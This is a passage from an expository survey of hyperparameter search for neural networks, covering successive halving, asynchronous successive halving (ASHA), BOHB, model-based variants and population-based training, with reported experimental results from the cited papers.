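Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, studied learning curves that do cross, using the amount of training data as the resource. About 14% of their curves were ill-behaved, meaning that more data sometimes made the error worse or that improvement came in sudden jumps. They also ran successive halving on two sets of five learning algorithms. It nearly always chose the best or second-best algorithm from the set whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when curves crossed frequently. The algorithms were mostly older methods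 with default settings, so the 14% is weak evidence about neural networks.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from larger models in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) further trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. The researchers varied DPO's learning rate and a hyperparameter that affects how closely the model stays to its starting point. They measured the rank correlation between scores after about 30% of training and scores at the end. A correlation of 1 means the runs ranked in the same order both times, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

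| Model size (parameters) | First dataset, all eleven benchmarks | Second dataset, chat benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 8 billion | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 14 billion | 0.63 | 0.65 |

These correlations are high enough to rule out poor configurations but too low to pick the winner reliably. They are lowest for the largest model on both datasets. If this trend held, early stopping would be less reliable for larger models. But each configuration was trained only once, and the search grids differed between model sizes on the first dataset, so the trend may not be real. Mahadik and colleagues recommend using early scores to decide which runs to continue first and advise against a universal stopping rule.

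They also simulated full searches by interpolating between their results. Each search had two workers, with time for about eight full runs per worker. Asynchronous successive halving clearly beat random search under two of the four interpolation methods, while a method that learned from earlier results but trained every configuration to the end clearly beat it under all four. Early stopping may have had little chance to help, because it first compared runs about a fifth of the way through training. When each worker had time for only one full run, no method did detectably better than random search.

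Validation loss predicted benchmark scores poorly in these experiments, even at the end of training. On average, the configuration with the lowest final loss scored about halfway between the best and worst configurations on the benchmarks. Successive halving needs a measure that reflects what the researcher wants from the model, which for DPO means running the benchmarks at every rung.

Early comparisons are riskier when researchers choose between optimisers, the rules that turn measured errors into parameter updates. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven of them on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate decayed. Changing only the weight decay could also make the loss fall faster at first but level off at a higher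 value, much as in the worked example. The team advises comparing only finished runs. Even the best optimisers needed only about 10% to 30% less training data than a well-tuned standard one, and the envelope argument implies that such small differences take the longest to judge.

### Ranking runs by predicted loss

A search can also rank unfinished runs by the loss they are likely to reach. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) describes a procedure that pauses all runs at set points, predicts how each will perform, and stops the fixed share with the worst predictions. The paper treats successive halving as a special case of this procedure.

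Bergsma and colleagues found a way to make such predictions for language models. They divided each run's loss curve by its final loss and found that models of different sizes then followed nearly the same curve if they had the same τ, learning-rate schedule and amount of training data per parameter. A small model trained to the end therefore gives the shape of the large model's curve. The researchers train the large model for part of its run and find the final loss that makes the two curves line up best.

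They tested this by tuning weight decay. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, choosing the run with the lowest current loss failed, but choosing by predicted final loss found a nearly optimal setting after 30% of training. For a 3.3-billion-parameter model, 10% was enough, and choosing by current loss also worked early on. In searches over batch size with fixed weight decay, the loss curves crossed because τ changed with the batch size. When they adjusted weight decay to keep τ constant, the curves stayed in order, and they could pick the best batch size after a quarter of the run.

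Topollai and Choromanska did something similar for warm-up. They fitted a formula to the first 32,000 steps of their runs and used it to choose a warm-up length for training to 128,000 steps. The chosen runs ended on average 0.003 above the lowest loss among the lengths tested, compared with 0.014 for a standard warm-up of 1,000 steps. Both methods need other runs to make their predictions. A laboratory without suitable small runs has to train them first, so it waits longer before it can stop any of the large ones.

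## Asynchronous successive halving on hundreds of workers

Successive halving cuts the compute a search needs, but it makes poor use of a large cluster. Every run in a rung has to finish before any can move up, so one slow or failed run can hold up the rest. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, removed this wait with the asynchronous successive halving algorithm (ASHA), which promotes a run as soon as it ranks high enough among the results so far. They tested it on up to 500 workers.

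### Why rungs leave workers idle

Each rung has fewer runs than the one below it, so more workers sit idle at each rung. *Automated Benchmark-Driven Design and Explanation of Hyperparameter Optimizers* (2021) lists this as a drawback of successive halving and Hyperband. With one worker for each run in the 81-epoch bracket, the workers would spend less than 5% of the available time training.

Spare workers can start another bracket in the meantime. *BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) does this in its version of Hyperband, which also replaces most random configurations with ones proposed by a model similar to TPE. This keeps more workers busy, but each bracket still can't move past a rung until every run in that rung has finished.

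Hyperparameters often affect how long a run takes. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of searching over the number of filters (pattern detectors) in each layer of an image network, where networks with fewer filters train faster. Franceschi and colleagues illustrate the delay with two workers and four runs in the bottom rung. One worker has a run that takes much longer than the others, so the other worker finishes the remaining three and then waits.

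Large rungs are more likely to have this problem. If one run in a hundred stalls, a rung of 81 runs has a 56% chance of containing at least one stalled run. Dropped jobs, which end early because a computer fails or another user takes it, cause the same delay, and long runs are the most likely to be dropped. With a 0.1% chance of failure in each unit of time, a run lasting 256 units has a 23% chance of failing.

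Li and colleagues simulated stragglers and failures in a search on 25 workers that started from 256 configurations. They lengthened each run by a random amount and gave it a fixed chance of failing in each unit of time. When run lengths varied widely, ASHA trained many more configurations to the end than synchronous halving did. It also produced its first finished model much sooner when stragglers and failures were both common.

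Separate brackets also waste information, because each bracket compares only its own runs. A run that comes 28th out of 81 in a strong bracket stops, even if it would have ranked in the top ten of the next bracket. Running more brackets never improves the estimate of the cutoff for the top third.

### Promoting runs without waiting

ASHA keeps one set of rungs that grow as results arrive. Whenever a worker becomes free, the program gives it work by the following rule:

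1. Starting from the highest rung below R, look for a run that is now in the best 1/η of its rung and has not yet moved up. If there is one, train it to the next rung.
2. If no rung has such a run, start a new random configuration in the bottom rung.

Suppose η = 3 and the first three runs have losses of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.50. The run with 0.45 moves up, and the other two pause. After six results, the top third has two places. If the three new runs all have losses above 0.50, the paused run with 0.50 takes the second place. In synchronous halving, that run would already have been discarded.

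Workers don't sit idle, because a free worker can start a new configuration when there is none to promote. A slow job occupies only its own worker, and a dropped job loses only one result. The researcher doesn't need to choose the number of configurations in advance, and can use the best intermediate result at any time.

Asynchrony makes a search harder to reproduce because promotions depend on which results arrive first. Li and colleagues built ASHA into the commercial platform of Determined AI, where two of them worked, and had the platform record the order of promotions so that users could replay a search. Resuming a run faithfully also requires saving the state of the random number generators and the position in the data.

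### How soon the first finished model arrives

Li and colleagues work through an example with nine workers, R = 9 and η = 3. Runs are compared after 1 and 3 units of training, and each unit takes one unit of time. Each worker starts with a new configuration. After 1 unit, the best three configurations train to 3 units while the other six workers start new ones. The best of the three then trains to 9 units.

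| Milestone | Time if runs restart at each rung | Time if runs resume from checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| First nine runs reach 1 unit of training | 1 | 1 |
| Best three reach 3 units | 4 | 3 |
| Best one reaches 9 units | 13 | 9 |

One full run takes 9 units of time, so the first finished model arrives after 13/9 of a full run if runs restart, and after one full run if they resume. With more rungs, restarting takes 1 + 1/η + 1/η² + … full runs, which stays below 2 for η = 2 and below 1.5 for η = 3. If each worker instead ran a whole bracket of nine runs by itself, the first finished model would take 27 units, or three full runs.

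Synchronous halving spread over the nine workers would also finish in 13 or 9 units if every run took exactly the expected time. Even then, ASHA would have an advantage because the other workers keep testing new configurations. When run lengths vary, ASHA also avoids waiting for the slowest run at each rung.

Adding workers beyond the first nine lets the search test more configurations but can't produce a finished model any sooner. With 900 workers, the search would test 900 configurations in the first unit of time and produce its first finished models, about 100 of them, after 9 units. As in random search, the extra configurations help less when the effective number of hyperparameters is high.

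### The cost of promoting too early

ASHA sometimes promotes a run because the other early runs were weak. If the first three configurations all fail to train, ASHA still promotes the best of them. Better results can also arrive after it has promoted a weaker run. In the example with losses of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.50, suppose the next three runs score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.70. ASHA promotes the runs with 0.30 and 0.35 after already promoting the one with 0.45, so it has promoted three of the six runs when only two belong in the top third.

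Li and colleagues estimate that the number of wrong promotions from the bottom rung grows roughly as √*n*, where *n* is the number of configurations tested. After *k* results, the estimated cutoff for the top 1/η is typically off by a share of all configurations proportional to 1/√*k*. The next run is misjudged if it falls between the estimated and true cutoffs, and the chance of that is about the same share. Adding 1/√*k* over all the results from 1 to *n* gives about 2√*n*, so the total grows as √*n*.

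For 10,000 configurations, √*n* gives an estimate of 100 wrong promotions. With η = 4, about 2,500 configurations should move up, so wrong promotions would make up around 4% of the total. For 100 configurations, the same estimate gives 10 wrong promotions for 25 places, or 40%.

The argument is heuristic. It gives a growth rate but not the constant factor, so the 100 could be 50 or 200. Runs in the higher rungs are also no longer independent draws, because they were promoted for beating other runs. Li and colleagues expect, but do not show, that this matters little. Results also don't always arrive in random order. If small networks finish first, the earliest promotions are chosen only from small networks. In the team's single-worker tests, though, ASHA did about as well as synchronous halving, so wrong promotions did little harm there.

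Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Hyper-Tune*, consider mistaken promotions a large enough problem to be worth reducing. Their variant delays each promotion until the rung has at least η results for every run promoted from it, including the one about to be promoted. In the example with six runs, only one of the two good late arrivals could be promoted immediately, and the other would have to wait for the ninth result.

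Hyper-Tune reports a test of its full system on an internet company's recommendation model, using more than a billion data points and ten workers over 48 hours. The measure was AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Version | Change in AUC from the company's manual settings |
|---|---|
| Full Hyper-Tune | +0.87% |
| Without delayed promotion | +0.75% |
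| Without its model of the search space | +0.56% |
| Without its method for choosing brackets | +0.54% |
| ASHA | −0.05% |

Delaying promotions helped the least of the three additions. On this task, ASHA seems to have lost more from drawing configurations at random and from always starting runs with the smallest amount of resource.

### Tests with 16 and 25 workers

Li and colleagues first compared the methods on two searches for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They ran each search five times per method, using 25 workers for 150 minutes each time. In the easier search, all the networks had the same architecture. The harder one also varied the batch size and the number of layers and filters.

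With 25 workers, ASHA tested more than 1,000 configurations of the easier network in just over 40 minutes. It found one with an error below 21% in about the time needed to train a single model, compared with nearly 400 minutes on one worker. The speedup was only about ten because a few hundred configurations were enough to find a good one, and testing more added little. On the harder search, ASHA reduced the time to reach an error of 23% from about 700 minutes to under 25, a speedup roughly proportional to the number of workers.

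ASHA found a good configuration 1.5 times as fast as synchronous halving and BOHB on the easier search, although BOHB's final configuration was slightly better. On the harder search, ASHA clearly beat both. A full run there took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes, so workers running the synchronous methods spent much of their time waiting for slower runs to finish. BOHB did worse than synchronous halving, which chose configurations at random, because BOHB's model tended to select networks that took longer to train, so it finished fewer of them.

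Li and colleagues compared ASHA with population-based training, which changes the hyperparameters of a group of runs during training. ASHA did better on the easier search, where even its worst repetition beat the average for population-based training. The two methods performed about equally on the harder search, for which Li and colleagues had to adapt population-based training because a run can't copy another's parameters if the two networks have different shapes.

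The team then used 16 workers to run two searches for network architectures, with a maximum of 300 epochs per run and η = 4. One was for image classifiers and the other for recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. The team measured the recurrent networks by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

| Method | Image classifier, final test error | Recurrent network, final perplexity |
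|---|---|---|
| ASHA | 3.24% | 63.5 |
| BOHB | 3.36% | 64.2 |
| Synchronous halving | 3.42% | 64.3 |

These differences are small and are averaged over four repetitions. ASHA's gain in speed was larger. It reached 10% error nearly twice as fast as the other two methods, and a perplexity of 80 nearly three times as fast. Standard population-based training couldn't run on these searches.

Population-based training could run on another search, which used 16 GPUs to tune a fixed recurrent network. It led at first, but ASHA soon overtook it, and their final results didn't overlap in any of the five repetitions. After further training, ASHA's best configuration reached a perplexity of 56.3, compared with 57.3 in the paper that introduced the network.

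### Five hundred workers against Vizier

The largest experiment used 500 workers to tune recurrent language models of different sizes. Li and colleagues compared ASHA with the default method in Vizier, Google's internal tuning service, which uses a model to choose configurations. ASHA found a good configuration in about the time needed to train one model fully, the minimum for any search that trains a model to completion. It reached a perplexity of 80 about three times as fast as Vizier. Its best model had a perplexity of 76.6, compared with a published 78.4 for a network as large as the largest in the search.

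The reported Vizier results come from runs without its early-stopping rule. The researchers left out results with the rule because the Vizier team had told them that a bug in its code hurt its performance. They also say that early stopping usually makes Vizier about three times faster, which is the same size as ASHA's lead. The experiment therefore mainly shows the value of stopping runs early on a large cluster, and gives little evidence of how ASHA compares with Vizier at its best.

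Some configurations also had perplexities orders of magnitude above the average, which made it harder for Vizier to model the search space. Capping the scores at 1,000 did not fully solve the problem. ASHA uses only how the results rank, so extreme values don't affect it.

The 500-worker search took weeks, and repeating it on one worker would have taken many years, so there is no direct measure of its speedup. Smaller experiments show how much the speedup varies between tasks. Each row of the table compares the time a method took to reach a given result with the time the same method took on one worker.

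| Method and task | Workers | Speedup | Speedup per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASHA, easier image classifier search | 25 | about 10 | 0.4 |
| ASHA, harder image classifier search | 25 | about 28 | 1.1 |
| BOHB, small neural network | 32 | about 15 | 0.5 |
| Hyper-Tune, decision trees on tabular data | 64 | 18 | 0.3 |
| Hyper-Tune, artificial test function | 256 | 146 | 0.6 |

A speedup slightly above one per worker is probably due to chance and rounding. Only the harder image search comes close to a perfect speedup. The speedup depends on the task as well as the method, because extra workers add little once a search has tested enough configurations.

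### Faster runs or more runs

To get a finished model in less time than a full run takes on a single processor, a laboratory has to split each run over several processors. This leaves fewer processors for other configurations, and it is inefficient because the processors have to exchange results as they train.

Li and colleagues estimated this trade-off for training Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet with a cluster of 128 GPUs. Training one model would take 24 days on one of these GPUs. They used a performance model called Paleo to predict how much each additional GPU would help, and concluded that efficiency would stay at 75% or more with up to 16 GPUs per model. At exactly 75%, 16 GPUs do the work of 12, which gives the following figures.

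| GPUs per model | Models training at once | Days to train a model | Models finished in 24 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 24 | 128 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 96 |

With 16 GPUs per model, the laboratory finishes a quarter fewer models, but it has the first eight after two days. It can use those results to choose the next eight, which it couldn't do with 128 models that all finish on the last day. A laboratory with only one week would need at least four GPUs per model to finish any. These predictions are for hardware that is now old, and the efficiency of splitting a run depends on the model and on the connections between processors.

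The resources ASHA needs also change during a search. The bottom rung has many short runs that each need only one processor. Once the search has started every configuration it will test, a few long runs remain in the upper rungs, and many free workers could speed them up. Determined AI's platform reassigns GPUs as this happens and shares them between users. On a 32-GPU cluster, a search with eight runs that can each use four GPUs would get all 32, then drop to 16 when a second user submitted a large search. *HyperSched* (2020) deals with the related problem of moving resources between runs under a fixed deadline.

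### Adding a model of the search space

ASHA draws its configurations at random, without using earlier results to favor promising parts of the search space. BOHB chooses configurations using a model fitted to the highest rung with enough results, but still draws a fixed share at random in case the model is misleading. In simulated searches over six hyperparameters of a neural network, Falkner and colleagues found that BOHB matched Hyperband's final result in a hundredth of the time. The two performed equally well at the start, when BOHB's model had few results to fit.

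Klein, Tiao and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Asynchronous Hyperparameter and Neural Architecture Search*, combined asynchronous promotion with a single Gaussian process fitted to results from all the rungs, so that a loss after three epochs helps to predict the loss after 27. For runs still in progress, the program draws possible outcomes from the model and averages over them when choosing the next configuration. They tested the method on a small network for tabular data with 1 to 16 workers. In most cases, it found a good configuration about as fast as the search that chose configurations at random did with twice as many workers.

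Their results for ASHA itself were less favourable than those of Li and colleagues. On NAS-Bench-201, a set of recorded results for image network architectures, ASHA with eight workers beat synchronous Hyperband and BOHB, but took much longer than random search to find a reasonable architecture. On this benchmark, an architecture's rank during the first 100 epochs is a poor predictor of its rank at 200, and many random architectures do fairly well, so early stopping helps little at first.

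The stopping version of ASHA changes the rule slightly. A run that reaches a rung either continues immediately or ends for good, and it always continues if the rung has fewer than η results. The first few runs therefore train much further, which gives the search some complete results early. Klein and colleagues found this version faster than the original on the architecture benchmark and equally good on the small network. It also needs no paused runs. Their implementation of the original rule restarted each promoted run from scratch because saving and restoring runs spread over several machines was difficult.

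Other comparisons suggest that adding a model doesn't always improve on ASHA. Salinas, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression*, simulated searches on 13 tasks with four workers and 30 repetitions. Most methods that added a model to early stopping were statistically indistinguishable from ASHA, but the paper's own method, CQR, did significantly better. CQR predicts a range of likely losses for each configuration, then adjusts the width of the ranges to fit held-out results. This allows for noise that varies greatly across the search space, as when a high learning rate makes training erratic. To combine CQR with ASHA's stopping rule, Salinas and colleagues gave it the latest loss of every run, however far the run had trained.

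The speed of the model that chooses configurations matters on large clusters, because hundreds of workers may be waiting for their next ones. In tests by Salinas and colleagues, a Gaussian process with 1,024 results took about nine times as long as CQR. *Asynchronous Decentralized Bayesian Optimization for Large Scale Hyperparameter Optimization* (2022) combines asynchronous halving with an optimiser that doesn't rely on one central program.

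Some newer methods try to end the search itself sooner. Bohdal, Balles and colleagues (2022), in *PASHA*, start with a low maximum resource and add another rung only if the top two rungs rank the configurations differently, ignoring differences small enough to be noise. They report that this finds configurations about as good as ASHA's with much less compute. The chosen configuration still needs a full run afterwards, so getting the final model takes at least as long as that run. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) extrapolates each run's learning curve and ends the search once the leader is far enough ahead, taking into account the researcher's prior beliefs.

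Mahadik and colleagues included several of these methods in their DPO simulations. The table shows the average gain over random search, with a range covering the four interpolation methods. The unit is roughly one standard deviation between configurations.

| Method | Stops runs early | Learns from results | Gain over random search | Clear gains out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASHA | Yes | No | 0.01 to 0.08 | 2 |
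| BOHB | Yes | Yes | 0.03 to 0.10 | 3 |
| TPE | No | Yes | 0.04 to 0.09 | 3 |
| CQR | No | Yes | 0.08 to 0.16 | 4 |

All the gains were modest. They were largest for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and almost absent at 1.7 billion. These were small searches over two hyperparameters, whereas ASHA was designed for searches that test far more configurations than there are workers. The simulated budgets also left out the compute time for running benchmarks, although evaluation used 3,395 of the whole project's 11,849 GPU-hours.

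## Population-based training, which changes hyperparameters during a run

Population-based training (PBT) changes hyperparameters during a run, whereas random search, Hyperband and ASHA keep the configuration chosen at the start. PBT trains a group of models in parallel, replaces the ones that fall behind with copies of better ones, and continues training the copies with slightly different hyperparameters. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. It is especially popular in reinforcement learning, where a model, often called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect rewards.

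### Copy, perturb and train on

The group of models is called a population, and each model in it is a member. In a typical version, PBT works as follows:

1. Start every member with random parameters and a random configuration.
2. Train each member for a fixed interval, such as 2,000 steps.
3. Score each member on the measure the researcher cares about.
4. If a member is in the bottom 20%, overwrite its parameters and hyperparameters with those of a random member from the top 20%.
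5. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by either 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random, and return to step 2.

Members outside the bottom 20% continue unchanged. Each member saves its score and parameters to shared storage and compares its score with the latest ones there, so no member has to wait for the others.

The final model has usually trained under a schedule, meaning a series of hyperparameter values. For example, if its learning rate started at 0.01 and was multiplied by 0.8 in each of ten rounds of copying, it would fall to about 0.001, a gradual decay that nobody specified in advance. PBT extends its most promising schedules one interval at a time, which is much easier than searching over complete schedules, since even three possible values in each of ten intervals give 59,049 schedules.

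With one worker per member, the search takes about as long as a single run, plus some time for scoring and copying. A new configuration continues from a partly trained model, so it doesn't need a run of its own. The total compute is still enough to train every member in full, but there is far more feedback during the search than in random search. One of the 2017 experiments trained 32 members for 400,000 steps each and compared them every 2,000 steps, so there were 199 chances to act on results before training ended.

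Population-based training takes longer when there are fewer workers than population members. Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, tuned the learning rate of WaveNet, a speech generator, on five workers. Simulating a population of 20 took about three times as long per interval as a population of five. For the same total compute, the population of five gave the better model, but the population of 20 found a schedule that reached a lower loss in a given number of training steps. A larger population may therefore be worthwhile if the laboratory plans to reuse the schedule.

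### A toy example with two workers

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the benefit of copying with a model that has two parameters, θ₀ and θ₁. Its true score is

*Q* = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²),

which is highest when both parameters are zero. The training procedure can't use this formula, so it maximises a substitute,

1.2 − (*h*₀θ₀² + *h*₁θ₁²),

where *h*₀ and *h*₁ are hyperparameters. Both workers start with parameters (0.9, 0.9), where *Q* is −0.42. The first has hyperparameters (1, 0), so it trains only θ₀. The second has (0, 1) and trains only θ₁. Left alone, each worker brings one parameter to zero and leaves the other at 0.9, so its score levels off at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39.

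Now suppose the weaker worker copies the other's parameters every four steps but keeps its own hyperparameters. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that four steps halve the parameter a worker is training, and that the second worker copies the first if they tie. The table shows the parameters just before each copy.

| Steps | Best score without copying | First worker, with copying | Second worker, with copying | Best score with copying |
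|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.42 | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9) | −0.42 |
| 4 | 0.19 | (0.45, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.45) | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.34 | (0.225, 0.9) | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.38 | (0.225, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.225) | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.39 | (0.11, 0.45) | (0.225, 0.225) | 1.10 |

When one worker copies the other, it builds on the other's progress and trains the parameter that the other was not training. The best model has alternated between the two settings, and its score approaches the maximum of 1.2. Fixed hyperparameters of (1, 1) would also have worked, but the example assumes that the researcher doesn't know this and can do only two runs. In the original version, the worker that copies also changes its hyperparameters slightly, but most of the improvement came from the copying.

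### Gains over random search and hand tuning

The 2017 experiments covered three sets of games, translation from English to German, and image generation.

| Task | Members | Measure | Baseline | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels in 3D worlds | 40 | Share of human performance | 93% | 106% |
| Atari, four games | 80 | Share of human performance | 147% | 181% |
| StarCraft II, six small tasks | 30 | Share of human performance | 36% | 39% |
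| Translation | 32 | BLEU (overlap with human translations) | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score (how recognisable and varied the images are) | 6.45 | 6.89 |

For the games, the baseline was random search with the same number of workers and training steps. The translation baseline was harder to beat because researchers had already extensively tuned its settings by hand and with Bayesian optimisation. For image generation, Jaderberg and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules with 45 workers each and used the best as the baseline.

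The gains varied within each set of games. Among the Atari games, PBT raised the score from 6,506 to 9,001 on Ms. Pac-Man, but only from 2,166 to 2,292 on Enduro. The translation result is for a small network with a reduced batch size, so it doesn't show that PBT would improve the best translation systems of the time.

People already used some of the schedules. In translation, the learning rate started low, rose by three orders of magnitude and then decayed, much like the hand-tuned schedule. Others were less obvious, such as the schedule for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The dropout rate rose almost tenfold, fell back and then slowly rose again.

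### Population size and the two kinds of copying

Jaderberg and colleagues repeated the Atari experiment with smaller populations. The table shows the change in score relative to random search with the same number of workers, based on averages over three repetitions.

| Members | Amidar | Gravitar | Ms. Pac-Man | Enduro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −13% | +4% | −2% | +7% | −1% |
| 20 | +49% | +8% | +8% | +18% | +21% |
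| 40 | +41% | +12% | +32% | +7% | +23% |
| 80 | +47% | +26% | +38% | +6% | +29% |

With 10 members, PBT did no better than random search on average. Most of the gain appeared by 20 members, and going from 20 to 80 added only eight percentage points. Jaderberg and colleagues found that 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent improvements. Small populations start with little variety, and copying reduces it quickly. In each of the two populations whose ancestry the team traced, every final member descended from a single initial member.

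Another test removed parts of the method, using a population of 20 on four DeepMind Lab levels. Full PBT scored 68 on average, and random search scored 58. Copying parameters without changing hyperparameters scored 55, and adapting hyperparameters without copying parameters scored 43. Copying parameters alone beat random search on two of the four levels, but only full PBT beat it on all four.

Changing the hyperparameters during the run also mattered. When the team trained agents with the hyperparameters fixed at PBT's final values, the agents did worse than with full PBT.

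### Why greedy selection goes wrong

PBT selects members by their current scores, so it has the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues described and favours learning rates that are too low. The error can build up because each round tends to select members with lower rates and then perturbs those reduced rates.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, compared a learning-rate schedule found by PBT with a hand-tuned one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. PBT used 50 workers to tune the learning rate of an image classifier, and lowered it from the start. A new network trained on the resulting schedule reached 71.7% accuracy, against 76.6% with the hand-tuned schedule, which kept the rate high for much longer.

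Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. The first group runs ordinary PBT. For the second group, separate workers called evaluators copy a member's parameters, train them with the first group's hyperparameters, and measure how fast the score rises. A member with a high learning rate may have a poor score now but improve rapidly once the rate falls, so this test protects it. When an evaluator's model is improving significantly faster than the first group's best member, the best member copies the evaluator's parameters. FIRE PBT assumes that if two networks have similar scores and hyperparameters, the one improving faster will finish better.

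FIRE PBT's schedule reached 76.5%, much better than PBT's and about the same as the hand-tuned one. But finding it took the compute of 50 full runs, and researchers already had the hand-tuned schedule. The method would be more valuable on a new task with no established schedule.

In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025), Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues trace the problem to how often selection happens. They trained 32 agents on five simulated movement tasks and compared them every million steps. On a walking task, PBT scored 3,822 after 50 million steps and random search scored 3,309. After a billion steps, PBT had barely improved, to 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005. PBT finished behind random search on four of the five tasks.

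Falling learning rates were only part of the cause. In another experiment, the team fixed all the hyperparameters and let PBT copy only parameters. It sometimes did worse than 32 independent runs, because repeated copying had made the agents too similar to find better solutions. On two tasks, however, copying alone beat the independent runs, and tuning hyperparameters as well made the results worse. Some of PBT's gains in reinforcement learning therefore come from copying agents that happened to explore well, rather than from better hyperparameters.

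Longer intervals reduce both problems but leave poor members training for longer. Doulazmi and colleagues used four groups of eight agents, with selection every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. An agent can copy both parameters and hyperparameters from a group with less frequent selection than its own. It can copy only parameters from a group with more frequent selection, which keeps hyperparameters chosen for short-term improvement from spreading. This version had the highest score on all five tasks, both early and late.

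Eight agents are too few to split this way. For populations of that size, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, start with an interval of 1% of the training budget and double it whenever progress stalls. At each restart, half the models keep a shrunken copy of earlier parameters with added noise, and the rest start from new random parameters. Across eight tasks, this method did significantly better than four earlier variants of PBT, even when each variant used the best of four intervals for each task. A fifth variant, BG-PBT, scored slightly higher when its interval was tuned the same way, but the difference was not significant and the tuning took four times as much compute. The new method also beat random search and ASHA.

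### What the guarantees cover

The original PBT had no mathematical guarantee, and its random perturbations explore slowly when the population is small. Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020), in *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits*, replaced the random perturbations with PB2, a form of Bayesian optimisation. PB2 uses a Gaussian process to predict how much each configuration would improve the score over the next interval. It gives less weight to older results because the best settings change during training.

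With four agents, ordinary PBT did worse than random search on three of four control tasks, while PB2 beat both on those three. PB2 also did better with a badly chosen search range. On a task where a simulated robot learns to walk, widening the range of batch sizes to include very inefficient ones reduced PBT's median score to −12, compared with 203 for PB2.

The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the best possible improvement in an interval and the improvement achieved. If *f*ₜ(*x*) is the improvement in interval *t* under configuration *x*, the total regret after *T* intervals is

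*R* = Σ [*f*ₜ(*x*ₜ*) − *f*ₜ(*x*ₜ)],

where *x*ₜ* is the best configuration for that interval and *x*ₜ the one used. Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that the average regret, *R*/*T*, approaches zero as training continues, provided that the effect of the hyperparameters changes slowly enough. They took this to mean that PB2 approaches the best final score.

That last step fails when an early choice affects what the model can gain later. Suppose a high learning rate adds 2 points in the first interval and allows a gain of 6 in the second, while a low rate adds 3 points and then allows no more than 1. A greedy schedule, which chooses the larger immediate gain each time, has zero regret in both intervals but a final score of 4, although 8 was possible. In *To be greedy, or not to be*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) find that Bayesian versions of PBT are guaranteed only to approach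 the results of the greedy schedule, which may not be the best one. In their tests, no variant was best both when short-term gains helped long-term performance and when they harmed it.

### Networks with different shapes

PBT has to copy parameters between networks, so it is poorly suited to comparing architectures, which Dalibard and Jaderberg called an open research question. The system that tuned WaveNet partly solves this for hyperparameters that alter the network by copying only the parameters that have a match in the new network.

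BG-PBT uses distillation, which trains the new network to imitate the old one. This works across architectures, but Chebykin and colleagues point out that researchers have to adapt the procedure and its own hyperparameters to each kind of task. Distillation also takes extra training, whereas copying the old network's weights takes almost no compute.

### Reinforcement learning of language models

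Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied PBT to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. The main experiments trained eight copies of a model with 4 or 9 billion parameters, each on four GPUs. PBT had higher average scores than eight independent runs with the same hardware and training time on all four benchmarks, which covered puzzles, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools.

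This version adapts PBT to noisy test scores and uneven training speeds. It compares members after equal running time, since some hyperparameters make each step much slower. Only members in the bottom quarter can change. If one is moderately behind the leader, PBT perturbs its hyperparameters but keeps its parameters. If it is far behind, PBT replaces its parameters with those of a strong member, randomly either keeps each hyperparameter or copies that member's value, and then perturbs the hyperparameters.

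On the puzzle benchmark, Xu and colleagues started one set of runs from carefully tuned hyperparameters and another from plausible but poor ones, including a learning rate twice as high. The table shows test accuracy near the end of 66 hours of training. The best model is the one with the highest validation score.

| Method | Tuned start, average | Tuned start, best model | Poor start, average | Poor start, best model |
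|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| PBT, copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Full PBT | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

When the starting hyperparameters were already tuned, the best independent run was almost as accurate as PBT, so PBT hardly helped a laboratory that needs only one good model. PBT made a very large difference when the starting hyperparameters were poor. The independent runs improved at first and then got worse, while PBT ended within about 1.5 percentage points of its result from the tuned start.

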